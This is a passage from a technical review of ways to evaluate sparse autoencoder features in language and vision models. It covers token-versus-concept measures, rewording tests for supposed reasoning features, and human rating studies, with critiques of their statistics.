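Surface rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases, punctuation, local grammar, markup and the spelling of programming commands. The model was not allowed to count a vague similarity in topic as a concept.

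Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each of several SAEs for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a language model from 2026. Only 17.2% of the features in a Batch Top-k SAE reached level 2, as did 16.8% in another SAE that encodes one token at a time. So simple features dominate in this larger, newer model too, as they did in GPT-2.

They also trained SAEs on whole passages. Their Mean-Chunk SAE averages the model's activity over 32 to 512 tokens before encoding it, so a single word has less influence. This raised the share of concepts to 34.8%. SAEs also trained to predict the activity of a neighbouring passage reached between 29.5% and 34.4% at three settings. With 1,000 features per SAE, chance could shift each share by about two or three percentage points either way, so the gap between token and passage SAEs under this rubric is too large to be due to chance.

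The fractions still depend heavily on how the rubric defines its levels. Named entities count as surface rules, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature would probably be level 1. But most researchers would call it conceptual, since it responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. Counting such features as concepts would give a higher fraction for the same dictionary.

The thresholds are also uneven. A surface rule must cover eight examples but a concept only six, so a level 2 feature can have four strong examples that don't fit the concept, and its specificity could be just 60% even where it fires strongly. A feature with a surface rule that covers seven examples, and no concept that fits, doesn't meet the criterion for any level. This gap doesn't change the share of concepts, but it would affect a comparison between levels 0 and 1.

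The 82.8% of Batch Top-k features that missed level 2 include both simple features with a clear surface rule, which may be perfectly interpretable, and features with no rule at all. If a report gives only the share of concepts, readers can't tell a dictionary full of clean word detectors from one full of noise.

### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on which meaning of complexity is at stake:

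| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature tied to a few tokens? | Entropy or concentration | Ignores context, and noise looks like a concept |
| Is it tied to a short phrase? | Word patterns | Misses long lists of phrases |
| Does it need much computation? | Probes at each layer | Misses information that isn't linearly readable |
| Is it abstract to a reader? | Three-level classification, or ratings by people | Depends on the rubric and the examples |

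Entropy is the easiest measure to start with, because it needs only the activations and the tokens. It is most informative when low, since a feature with nearly all its activation on one token is clearly tied to that token. If entropy is high, the next step is to check how well the feature's description predicts its activations on new text, and whether short word patterns predict them just as well.

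The probe score measures something else, so a high value shouldn't be used as evidence that a feature is abstract. For classification, it helps to publish the share of features at each of the three levels and to say how the rubric treats names. Someone comparing two SAEs should also use the same text and the same range of activation strengths for both, because a difference in either can change the scores even if the features are the same.

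## Testing whether a concept feature is responding to words

Editing the text is a more direct test of whether a feature follows a meaning, which high entropy doesn't establish. A conceptual feature should keep firing when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same, and stop when the meaning changes, even if the wording doesn't.

### Separating words from meaning

Wang and colleagues use the example of backtracking, in which a writer gives up one plan and tries another. The word "wait" often accompanies it. Four sentences, partly modelled on theirs, are enough to tell a feature for the word from a feature for the idea:

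| Text | Feature for "wait" | Feature for backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, the road is closed, so let's go back and take the other one. | on | on |
| The road is closed, so let's go back and take the other one. | off | on |
| Please wait by the entrance. | on | off |
| The museum opens at nine. | off | off |

Only the two middle sentences distinguish a feature for the word "wait" from a feature for backtracking. If a collection of text contains few sentences like these, the "wait" feature can score well on both specificity and sensitivity as a feature for backtracking. A feature that fires on the first three sentences responds to both the word and the idea.

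It is usually hard to change the meaning of a text without changing its words, but code makes it possible. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on the name "bar" if the program has defined "bar" as addition, but not if it has defined it as multiplication. The feature might just respond to a plus sign earlier in the program. To check, they wrote two programs that each define one function for adding and another for multiplying, so both contain a plus sign. In one program "bar" calls the adding function, and in the other it calls the multiplying function. The feature fired only in the first program.

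Editing a text can also show that a feature responds to its style. *PSF-Med* (2026) examines a feature in a model that answers questions about medical images. Formal questions, such as whether there is "radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly", activated the feature at a strength of 280 to 386. Casual versions, such as whether the image shows a big heart, kept it below 50. The feature still followed formality in pairs of questions that held words like "evidence" constant, which suggests that it was not just detecting those words.

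### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues used a series of such tests on a feature that seemed to respond to errors in code. They first saw it fire on a Python function with the arguments "left" and "right" that returned "left + rihgt". Several descriptions fit that observation, and each further test ruled one out:

| Test | Did the feature fire? | Description ruled out |
|---|---|---|
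| The same misspelt variable in C and Scheme | Yes | Errors in Python |
| "Turn rihgt" in directions written in English | No | Misspellings in general |
| Division by zero | Yes | Misspellings in code |
| A request to repeat a message −1 times | Yes | Misspellings in code |

The English test keeps the unusual string of letters but removes the programming error, and the last two tests do the reverse. The researchers also found that the feature fires on array overflows, attempts to add text to a number, and false assertions such as 1 == 2. They concluded that it represents a wide range of coding errors.

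They did not show that the feature covers all bugs, and they suspect that many features represent different kinds of errors. The additional examples can't show whether it does, because they come from texts where the feature was already active. Most of these examples would also crash a program or produce an error message, so a separate collection of bugs should include some that do neither, such as dividing by the wrong number when calculating an average.

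These tests don't rule out that the feature responds to anything surprising in code, since a misspelt variable, a division by zero and a negative number of repetitions are all unusual. A program that spells a variable "rihgt" throughout would help distinguish a feature for surprise from a feature for errors. The program looks odd but runs correctly, so a feature for errors should stay off.

### How often a feature survives rewording

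A single failure is hard to interpret when there are only a handful of hand-written tests. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured how often features fail when the text changes but the meaning stays the same. The experiment uses Serbian because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The conversion changes the characters but not the language, the wording or the meaning.

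Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. For each sentence, the test included features of Gemma 3 27B that fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and whose public descriptions named a topic or meaning. These features had already survived a change of language, alphabet and wording. Even so, they often failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence:

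| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 20.4% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.9% | 34.6% |

In the deepest layer tested, the features missed Serbian in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin letters. A feature described as "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in every form except Cyrillic Serbian. Differences in meaning can't explain these gaps. Karne suggests that the features are less reliable on forms of text that were rare in the model's training data.

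The rates depend on the method. Karne selected features that fired on English and Russian, which favours those languages in the comparison with Serbian. The experiment also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired only earlier would count as a miss. Still, if features like these miss about one English paraphrase in ten, a single miss doesn't prove that a feature detects words.

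### Candidates for a reasoning feature

The largest test of this kind concerns features that supposedly represent reasoning. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have looked for features that are more active on such text than on ordinary text. But written-out reasoning has its own vocabulary, including "wait", "let's" and "first, I need to". Ma and colleagues tested whether the features respond to the reasoning or to the vocabulary.

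Under one proposed test, a genuine reasoning feature must meet three requirements. It must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, not fire on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay stable when the wording of the reasoning changes.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts, each at most 64 tokens long, and recorded a feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the spread of the data:

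d = (average on reasoning texts − average on ordinary texts) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature averages 26 on reasoning and 10 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 20 on both, Cohen's d is 16 / 20, or 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Ma and colleagues kept the 100 highest-ranking features for each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection. In the main experiments, the average d for each group of 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

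Even with a large d, a feature's activations on reasoning texts and ordinary texts overlap a lot. In one version of the experiment, 100 selected features had an average d of 0.83, but a reasoning text activated them more strongly than an ordinary text in only about 67% of pairs. Many candidates were therefore far from reliable detectors of reasoning, even before further tests.

### Inserting the words into ordinary text

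Ma and colleagues next checked whether individual words were enough to activate the candidate features. For each feature, they found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts. They inserted three of these into ordinary texts of up to 64 tokens, either at the start, spread throughout, or in place of other words. They also tried inserting short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by its largest d across eight insertion methods.

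The results for the maths problems include both extremes of the main experiments:

| Class | Effect of inserting words | Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more, p < 0.01 | 23 | 58 |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 6 | 13 |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 16 | 19 |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or p of 0.05 or more | 55 | 10 |

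Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if inserting words had no effect. In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into the top three classes, meaning that they responded to inserted words. Including eight more configurations, which used other models or other ways of ranking features, widened the range to 43% to 96%.

Chance contributes little to these figures, even though they use the best of eight attempts. With 500 texts in each group, a d of 0.2 would occur by chance in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, so eight attempts would misclassify fewer than one feature in 100.

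A bigger problem is that the classes are based on the increase over ordinary text, not on how close a feature comes to its usual strength on reasoning. If inserted words raised the invented feature from 10 to 14, d would be 0.2 and the feature would count as weakly token-driven, even though the words would account for only a quarter of the gap between 10 and 26. If only large effects count, the share of token-driven features ranges from 1% to 66% across the 22 configurations.

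For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, Ma and colleagues did compare the altered texts with real reasoning:

| Text | Average activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary, with words inserted | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

They say the altered texts reach parity with reasoning, which is true of the average, but the median is less than half as high. The average combines features with very different strengths, so the most active ones can dominate it. Neither figure shows how close an individual feature came to its own peak.

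### Searching for counterexamples

The context-dependent features, which had responded little or not at all to inserted words, went through a stricter test. Ma and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, a feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that strongly activated it. The model proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting, then wrote two kinds of counterexamples:

- **False positives** are texts without reasoning that match the pattern. They counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning texts.
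- **False negatives** are paraphrases of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature. They counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

For a feature with a maximum activation of 600, a false positive had to activate it above 300 and a false negative had to stay below 30. Gemini wrote five candidate texts of each kind per round. The search stopped once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify the feature as a genuine reasoning feature or not.

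None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed, and none passed in the other eight configurations. One feature fired on the word "I" in "First, I need to". Its activation was about 677 both on plans for solving a problem and on a text about wiping a table. It barely activated on a paraphrase that began an arithmetic problem about marbles with "Start by noting". This is very strong evidence that this feature responds to a fixed phrase.

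Other counterexamples are less convincing. In one text that supposedly contains no reasoning, the writer is assembling a bookshelf and decides to look for the pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom, which is arguably simple reasoning. Some paraphrases also lose part of the original. In one, a first-person plan for answering a question about multilingual software becomes a plain statement that translation is not enough. Gemini both wrote the texts and made the final judgment, so an error about what counts as reasoning could affect both steps.

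A repeated search might also defeat almost any feature. If a feature missed 10% of paraphrases, roughly the rate Karne found in English, 50 independent paraphrases would have an 89% chance of including at least three misses. A deliberate search should do better than random paraphrasing. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that tiny changes designed to mislead could manipulate SAE-based readings in most of the scenarios they tested.

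But the searches in the reasoning study usually ended much sooner. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, without explaining why this is fewer than 248. For 75% of these, the search ended within two rounds, which is at most ten paraphrases. With a miss rate of 10%, ten random paraphrases would include at least three misses only about 7% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two studies define a miss differently, but it suggests that most of the candidates were more likely to miss a paraphrase than the features Karne tested, or that Gemini was very good at finding paraphrases they would miss.

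Running the same search on control features would help to decide between these explanations. The controls could be features that other tests have already tied to a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature or the addition feature. If most of those also failed, researchers would learn little from the search about reasoning in particular. If most passed, the failure of all 248 candidates would be much stronger evidence. Ma and colleagues did not test a control feature this way, and they don't list the power of a repeated search among their limitations.

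### Why an SAE might keep the cue

The theory described earlier, in which a sparsity penalty keeps a stable cue such as "wait" and removes variation spread over many directions, gives one reason to expect features for cue words. How much of the variation survives depends on the number of directions. In the earlier example, the cue had a strength of 3 and the penalty took 0.5 off every strength. Suppose the variable part has the same average squared length as the cue, but its strengths are random and can be positive or negative. The formula in the proof gives the share of squared length that remains:

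| Part of the activity | Share that remains |
|---|---|
| Cue, in one direction | 69% |
| Variable part, over 25 directions | 22% |
| Variable part, over 100 directions | 3% |
| Variable part, over 400 directions | About 0.01% |

If a Top-k SAE keeps 20 directions and the variable part covers 2,000, the corresponding proof implies that at most 19% of the variable part would remain on average.

The argument depends heavily on the cue being the only thing reasoning texts have in common. If the model also had a direction for backtracking that stayed stable across different wordings, the SAE could keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". The theory therefore explains what would happen if reasoning had no direction of its own, but it can't show that reasoning has none.

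### What the failed candidates leave open

Ma and colleagues call their definition of a reasoning feature "intentionally strict". It excludes a feature that responds to both the word "wait" and actual backtracking, because it would fire on "Please wait by the entrance". They concede that their results don't rule out such mixed features. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) found that suppressing features associated with step-by-step reasoning also disrupted the formatting of mathematical answers, which suggests a related mixture of reasoning and formatting.

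They also concede that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, or take a form that no single feature can capture. Testing features one at a time would miss such information. An assessor could instead combine the activations of several features into one score and check whether it holds up under the same changes of wording.

The results are therefore evidence against the common shortcut of labeling a feature "reasoning" because it is more active on reasoning texts. They don't show that the models lack representations of reasoning, or that an SAE could never find them.

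### A fixed test instead of a search

Wang and colleagues avoided an open-ended search by fixing the number of tests beforehand. They studied five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning, and cause and effect. For each kind, they used 400 passages to find the best feature in each SAE and kept another 100 for testing. They also set a threshold for how strongly a feature had to activate to count as detecting the reasoning, chosen so that no more than 5% of 208 ordinary documents would reach it.

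A language model then wrote two new versions of each test passage. One removed the cue words but kept the reasoning, and the other did the reverse. Before anyone measured the features, reviewers rejected failed rewrites without knowing which SAE was being tested.

For backtracking, the feature from the Mean-Chunk SAE, which averages activity over a passage, detected 66% of the passages without cue words. The features from two SAEs that encode one token at a time detected less than 5%. A feature that misses 34% of rewrites would miss three or four of ten paraphrases on average, so it would probably still fail the search by Ma and colleagues. A fixed test can measure this partial success.

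Wang and colleagues also scored each SAE by averaging two rates over the five kinds of reasoning: the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected. A Batch Top-k SAE scored 46.6%, and another SAE that encodes single tokens scored 25.9%. SAEs trained both to reconstruct a passage and to predict its neighbour scored between 59.2% and 64.0% at three settings. Those scores are only 9.2 to 14 points above the 50% that a feature would get by never firing, since it would detect none of the cue-free passages but reject all of the cue-only ones.

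The test also favours the passage SAEs. The cue-only texts had to include words that strongly activated the features from the two token-level SAEs, and the cue-free texts had to leave such words out. The texts were not similarly controlled for words that strongly activate the passage features. The 66% is therefore good evidence that the Mean-Chunk feature doesn't need the usual cues for backtracking, but the feature may depend on other words that the rewrites kept. A fairer comparison would find the words that most strongly activate each feature and build a separate set of tests around them.

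## Having people rate features

In the reasoning experiments, language models wrote the test texts and often judged the results. People can also judge features, and Bricken and colleagues used human raters in 2023 because they trusted no metric more than human judgment. Raters can either give an opinion on a scale or do a task with a right answer, such as picking out the text on which a feature is inactive.

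A rater giving an opinion can consider everything they see, including how well the excerpts and the promoted tokens fit together, but nobody can mark the opinion right or wrong. A task produces an accuracy score, which you can compare with chance, though people sometimes find the right answer without understanding the feature.

### The 14-point rubric

Bricken and colleagues asked for opinions. Their rater looked at excerpts from across a feature's activation range and at the tokens the feature promotes, formed an interpretation, and answered five questions about it. The rater scored each interval of activation strength separately. Here are two intervals of an invented feature that seems to respond to oven temperatures in recipes:

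| Question | Points | Strong interval | Weak interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How confident are you in the interpretation? | 0–3 | 2 | 2 |
| How well do the highlighted tokens fit it? | 0–5 | 5 | 2 |
| How well do the promoted tokens fit it? | 0–3 | 2 | 2 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, is there a clear gap in strength between them and the ones that do? | 0–1 | 1 | 1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
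| Total | 0–14 | 13 | 10 |

In the strong interval, every highlighted token is a temperature, such as "350" in "bake at 350". In the weak interval, most are speeds and prices. The feature strongly promotes "degrees" and "°F" but also promotes "dollars" much more weakly, so it loses a point on the third question and gains one on the fourth. The maximum score is 14 rather than 15 because the fourth question applies only when some promoted tokens don't fit, which rules out full marks on the third.

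Bricken and colleagues say that, "very subjectively", features seemed quite interpretable if they scored above 8. The weak interval scores above 8 even though most of its tokens are not temperatures. As the questions are worded, only the one about highlighted tokens depends on the interval. The others can add up to 9 points, so an interval could score above 8 even if none of its tokens fit the explanation.

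The total also hides vague interpretations. A rater could interpret a feature as "text" with full confidence and find that every token fits. The feature would then lose points only for specificity and score 11. Publishing the answers to each question would let readers see where a feature lost points.

### A study with one rater

Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, used the rubric to score 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons in a blinded rating. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant Jermyn could not form even a hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

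The rubric makes this gap look especially large. Every question refers to the interpretation, so a rater who has none must give 0 on every question, while a rater with even a tentative guess can give points on several. The 412 scores are also not independent, because there are about 2.5 intervals per feature or neuron, and the intervals of one feature share an interpretation.

The main weakness is that one person, Jermyn, did all the scoring. Jermyn had also helped write the rubric and had an interest in the result. Blinding reduces the risk of bias, but someone who had studied many features and neurons could probably still tell them apart, because a neuron's excerpts often mix several topics. Bias alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 12 against 0. But without a second rater, nobody can tell whether the typical feature deserves a 12 or Jermyn scored generously.

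### Yes, maybe or no

A simpler scale makes it easier to involve more people. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) used one to test whether the features of Gated SAEs are easier to interpret than those of another kind of SAE. A Gated SAE decides whether a feature is on separately from how strong it is. The sparsity penalty affects only the first decision, so the penalty doesn't shrink the strengths of active features.

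Raters saw features in random order, without knowing which SAE, layer or part of the layer each came from. They wrote down an explanation if they could find one and then chose "yes", "maybe" or "no" for whether the feature was interpretable. Five people rated 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. However, a technical problem put the Gemma features from attention steps in a separate batch, so the raters knew where those came from.

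Each rater judged equal numbers of Gated and standard features from the same places in the network. This makes it possible to compare features in pairs that share a rater, a model, a layer and a position. A strict rater who says "no" to both features in a pair then has no effect on the comparison. The researchers counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, and averaged the differences:

| Features compared | Gated minus standard | 90% interval | p |
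|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.06 |
| From MLP outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| From attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| From the residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

The residual stream is the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and each attention step and MLP adds its output to it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated features are at least comparable to standard ones, but can't say for certain that Gated features are better.

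With 171 pairs, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2, equivalent to one feature in ten changing from "no" to "yes". It would have needed about 390 pairs to detect a true difference of 0.13 equally reliably. The result for MLP outputs is clearer and would remain significant after a correction for testing three positions, so the overall average may hide a real improvement at that position.

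The researchers also found weak evidence that raters differed in their judgments. They could not measure agreement directly, because no two people rated the same feature. A rater who said "no" unusually often might have been strict or might have been given worse features.

In a later comparison with the same three answers, five raters judged features from JumpReLU, Gated and Top-k SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. Each rated one feature from each of 81 SAEs, which gave 405 ratings, or 135 for each kind of SAE. The three kinds received similar ratings. But with samples of this size, a difference in the share of "yes" answers would have to be about 17 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So the ratings rule out a dramatic difference, but not a smaller one that would still matter in practice.

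Raters in the two studies also answered different questions. In the first, they decided whether a feature had an explanation, particularly for its strongest examples. In the second, they saw examples from the whole activation range and decided whether the feature was mostly monosemantic. A feature that activates strongly on citations and weakly on Korean could get a "yes" in the first study and a "no" in the second, so the percentages are not comparable.

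The treatment of "maybe" can even reverse a comparison. Suppose raters judge 100 features from each of two invented dictionaries:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes / maybe / no | 60 / 10 / 30 | 45 / 45 / 10 |
| Average, with "maybe" as 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| Interpretable, if "maybe" counts as yes | 70% | 90% |
| Interpretable, if "maybe" counts as no | 60% | 45% |

Dictionary A is better for someone who needs features with a clear meaning, and B is better for someone who wants to avoid uninterpretable ones, but their average ratings are almost the same. Reporting all three counts shows the difference and takes little extra space.

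### Scores from 0 to 100

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had raters score features on a finer scale, from 0 to 100. They call the raters crowdworkers, but recruited them from a Slack channel for machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. For each feature, a rater saw shaded excerpts, the tokens on which the feature was most active, and the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the feature was switched off. The rater then wrote a description of the feature and scored its interpretability and semantic complexity separately.

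The features and neurons came from Pythia-70M. Some were random, and others were among the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a task. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and the other was to classify people's professions from their biographies. The average interpretability scores were:

| Selection | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
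| Largest effect on classifying professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

These raters also found features easier to interpret than neurons, which supports Jermyn's verdict, but random features scored only 20 points out of 100 higher than random neurons. Some of the contrast with the rubric scores of 12 and 0 must come from the scales. A 0 on the rubric always means that the rater had no hypothesis, whereas one rater could give 33 out of 100 for a faint suspicion and another could give it for a reasonable but incomplete explanation.

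The difference between 52.8 and 81.5 shows how much the ratings depend on which features people rate. Many of the features that affected the profession classifier respond to gendered pronouns and names, which are easy to recognise. The random sample is needed to judge whether a whole dictionary is interpretable, but understanding one behaviour requires looking at the features behind it.

The 2024 paper gives no results for semantic complexity. Such scores could show whether raters find only simple features interpretable, but raters would need careful instructions. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. A rater who makes this mistake will probably also overestimate the feature's complexity, because a political topic seems more abstract than a plural ending.

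Marks and colleagues also tested some human judgments by acting on them. They trained a profession classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier relied largely on gender. They examined the 67 features that mattered most to it and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Switching those off raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 62% to 88.5%. Choosing 55 features using data with gender labels instead gave the same accuracy. They had to abandon the procedure for neurons because almost none were interpretable. The gain in accuracy is better evidence than a high rating that people understood the features, although it applies only to distinctions as clear as the one between gender and profession.

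### Tasks with a right answer

The intruder test is older than SAEs. As Paulo and Belrose recount, Chang and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into topics. Participants saw words from one topic plus a word that did not belong, as in "planet, orbit, comet, butter, telescope". If they could reliably find the odd word, the topic made sense to people. In 2018, Subramanian and colleagues used the test on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

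Vision researchers developed a similar task. Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed participants the images that activated a unit most and those that activated it least, then asked which of two new images also activated it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues later used the task on nine vision models, with 80 units from each.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task, but participants can do better without understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which reveal little about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 53% of the time for the model ViT-B32 and 60% for ResNet-50. They could use the least activating images to work out what the unit did not respond to. If those images all show corn, for example, the new image with corn is probably the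 wrong choice.

In the original experiment, accuracy was 80% for ViT-B32 and 83% for ResNet-50, which made ResNet-50 look more interpretable. Colin and colleagues subtract the baselines and find that the order reverses, with ViT-B32 ahead by 27 points to 23. But subtraction is not the only possible correction. ResNet-50 starts from a higher baseline and so has less room to improve. A standard formula allows for this:

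corrected accuracy = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This calculation assumes that participants either know the answer or do no better than the baseline. It gives 0.27 / 0.47 for ViT-B32 and 0.23 / 0.40 for ResNet-50, or about 57% for both. The control experiment is therefore good evidence that raw scores mislead, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that ViT-B32 is more interpretable than ResNet-50.

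### The intruder test with SAE features

Paulo and Belrose adapted the test to SAE features, with four active texts and one intruder in each trial. The texts are 32 tokens long, and the tokens that activate the feature are highlighted. The intruder activates some other feature and has about as many highlighted tokens as the others, but in random places.

The two authors did the task themselves, on 56 features from SAEs for the small language model SmolLM2 135M. They shuffled the features so that they would not learn from seeing the same one many times in a row. Their average accuracy was 65%, compared with 20% for guessing, and it rose to 78% for texts from the highest tenths of the activation range. The formula above turns these figures into 56% and 73%. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

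The average is more reliable than the scores of individual features, most of which are based on 10 to 20 trials. A rater whose true accuracy on a feature is 65% has a 17% chance of getting at least 12 out of 15 trials right, which would make the feature look highly interpretable.

On a smaller set of 40 features, the scores of two human raters had a correlation of 0.87 (95% interval about 0.77 to 0.93). Each feature had only three to five trials, so chance should have lowered the correlation if the raters had seen different texts. They may well have seen the same ones, in which case the correlation partly reflects which trials were easy. A correlation also ignores constant differences between raters, so it could be this high even if one rater were always 20 points less accurate.

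Some features fire on several tokens in a row, while the intruder's highlighted tokens are in random places. A rater could then spot the intruder from where the highlights fall, without reading the text. Copying the pattern of highlights from one of the active texts onto the intruder would remove this clue.

The test also doesn't establish that a feature is monosemantic. Suppose a feature responds equally often to Korean text and to academic citations, and the rater can recognise both. The intruder is a recipe. With four active texts drawn at random, the results would be:

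| Active texts | How often | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All Korean or all citations | 12.5% | 100% |
| Two of each | 37.5% | 100% |
| Three of one, one of the other | 50% | 50% |

When two of the four active texts are citations and two are Korean, the recipe is the only text without a match. When three are of one kind, the rater has to guess between the recipe and the fourth active text. Overall accuracy is 75%, which is higher than the average for real features. If the feature always responded strongly to citations and weakly to Korean, accuracy would be 100%, because all four active texts come from the same tenth of the range and would therefore be of one kind. Mixing texts from different tenths, as Paulo and Belrose did in a second experiment with a language model, helps expose such a feature.

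### Understanding a feature without describing it

The intruder test doesn't require anyone to write a description of the feature, so a faulty description can't lower the feature's score. Paulo and Belrose also prefer the test because they reject the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a short phrase. They think it is enough if a person can grasp the meaning intuitively and so tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

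Many people can recognise a composer's style or a regional accent but would struggle to say how. A feature for the tone of a sarcastic review might be similar. If raters had to describe a feature, one like this would count as a failure, even though a person could use it to sort new texts.

On the other hand, several uses of features require a description in words. A researcher needs one to search a dictionary of a million features for those related to fraud, or to warn a colleague about what a feature does. People can also use a description to predict how the feature will respond to texts the rater has never seen. The rater may be able to do this by intuition, but other people can't check that intuition until the rater has judged those texts. And as the example with Korean and citations shows, a rater can succeed at the intruder test by noticing that texts are similar, without having a single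 idea of what the feature responds to.

An experiment could show how often people understand a feature that they can't describe. One group would see the four active texts and look for the intruder, as before. A second group would do the same task with new texts, but would see only the first group's description. If both groups were equally accurate, the description would have captured what the first group understood. If the second group did much worse, the description would have left out something in the texts. The 65% accuracy that Paulo and Belrose report shows that people can often do without a description, but not how many of those features are hard to describe.

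### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues treat these two abilities as separate and measure both. They trained SAEs on six vision models. To explain each feature, they showed participants a computer-generated image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, with heatmaps of where the feature fires in each photograph. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence in the description from 1 to 5.

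The score for a click depends on p, the share of the photograph's pixels that are cooler on the heatmap than the one clicked, and on m, the share that are cooler than the heatmap's average:

score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature fires on a small part of a photograph, so that 70% of the pixels are cooler than average. A click on a pixel hotter than 97% of the others scores 0.95, and a click on one hotter than 35% scores 0.25.

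Under Colin and colleagues' formula, random clicks score 0.75 − m/2 on average, which is 0.40 in the example. They say the average is 0.5 for any feature, but that is true only when m is 0.5. The error puts features that fire in a small area at a disadvantage, so it can't explain one of the main findings, that models with such features scored higher.

To score the descriptions, the researchers used CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, to measure how well the words match the part of each photograph where the feature fires most. Unrelated descriptions average 0.19 on this measure, and the scores in practice range from 0.13 to 0.35. The median click and description scores and the average confidence were:

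| Model | Training | Clicks (%) | Descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 80.0 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last for clicks and second to last for descriptions. The differences in confidence are small, but the result is a reason to be cautious about opinion scales, which cannot show such a mismatch between confidence and performance. The rubric used by Bricken and colleagues even awards up to three points for the rater's confidence.

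The two tasks ranked the six models similarly, with a correlation of 0.84, so models whose features are easy to locate also tend to have features that are easy to describe. This doesn't settle whether individual features can be understood without words, because a correlation between six averages gives little information about the features within each model.

Colin and colleagues conclude that the newer, more general models are less interpretable than the two trained on labelled images. This is clear for DINOv2 and SigLIP, but for clicks, DINOv3 and CLIP are within a point of ViT-S. The researchers also found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on other tasks, though with only six models, a correlation must be above about 0.8 to be significant.

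Participants might also click accurately without understanding a feature, because photographs usually have their main subject near the middle and many features fire on it. Showing some participants the explanation of a different feature would measure how much clicking on the main subject helps, much as in the control experiment for the two-image task.

### Choosing raters and dividing up the work

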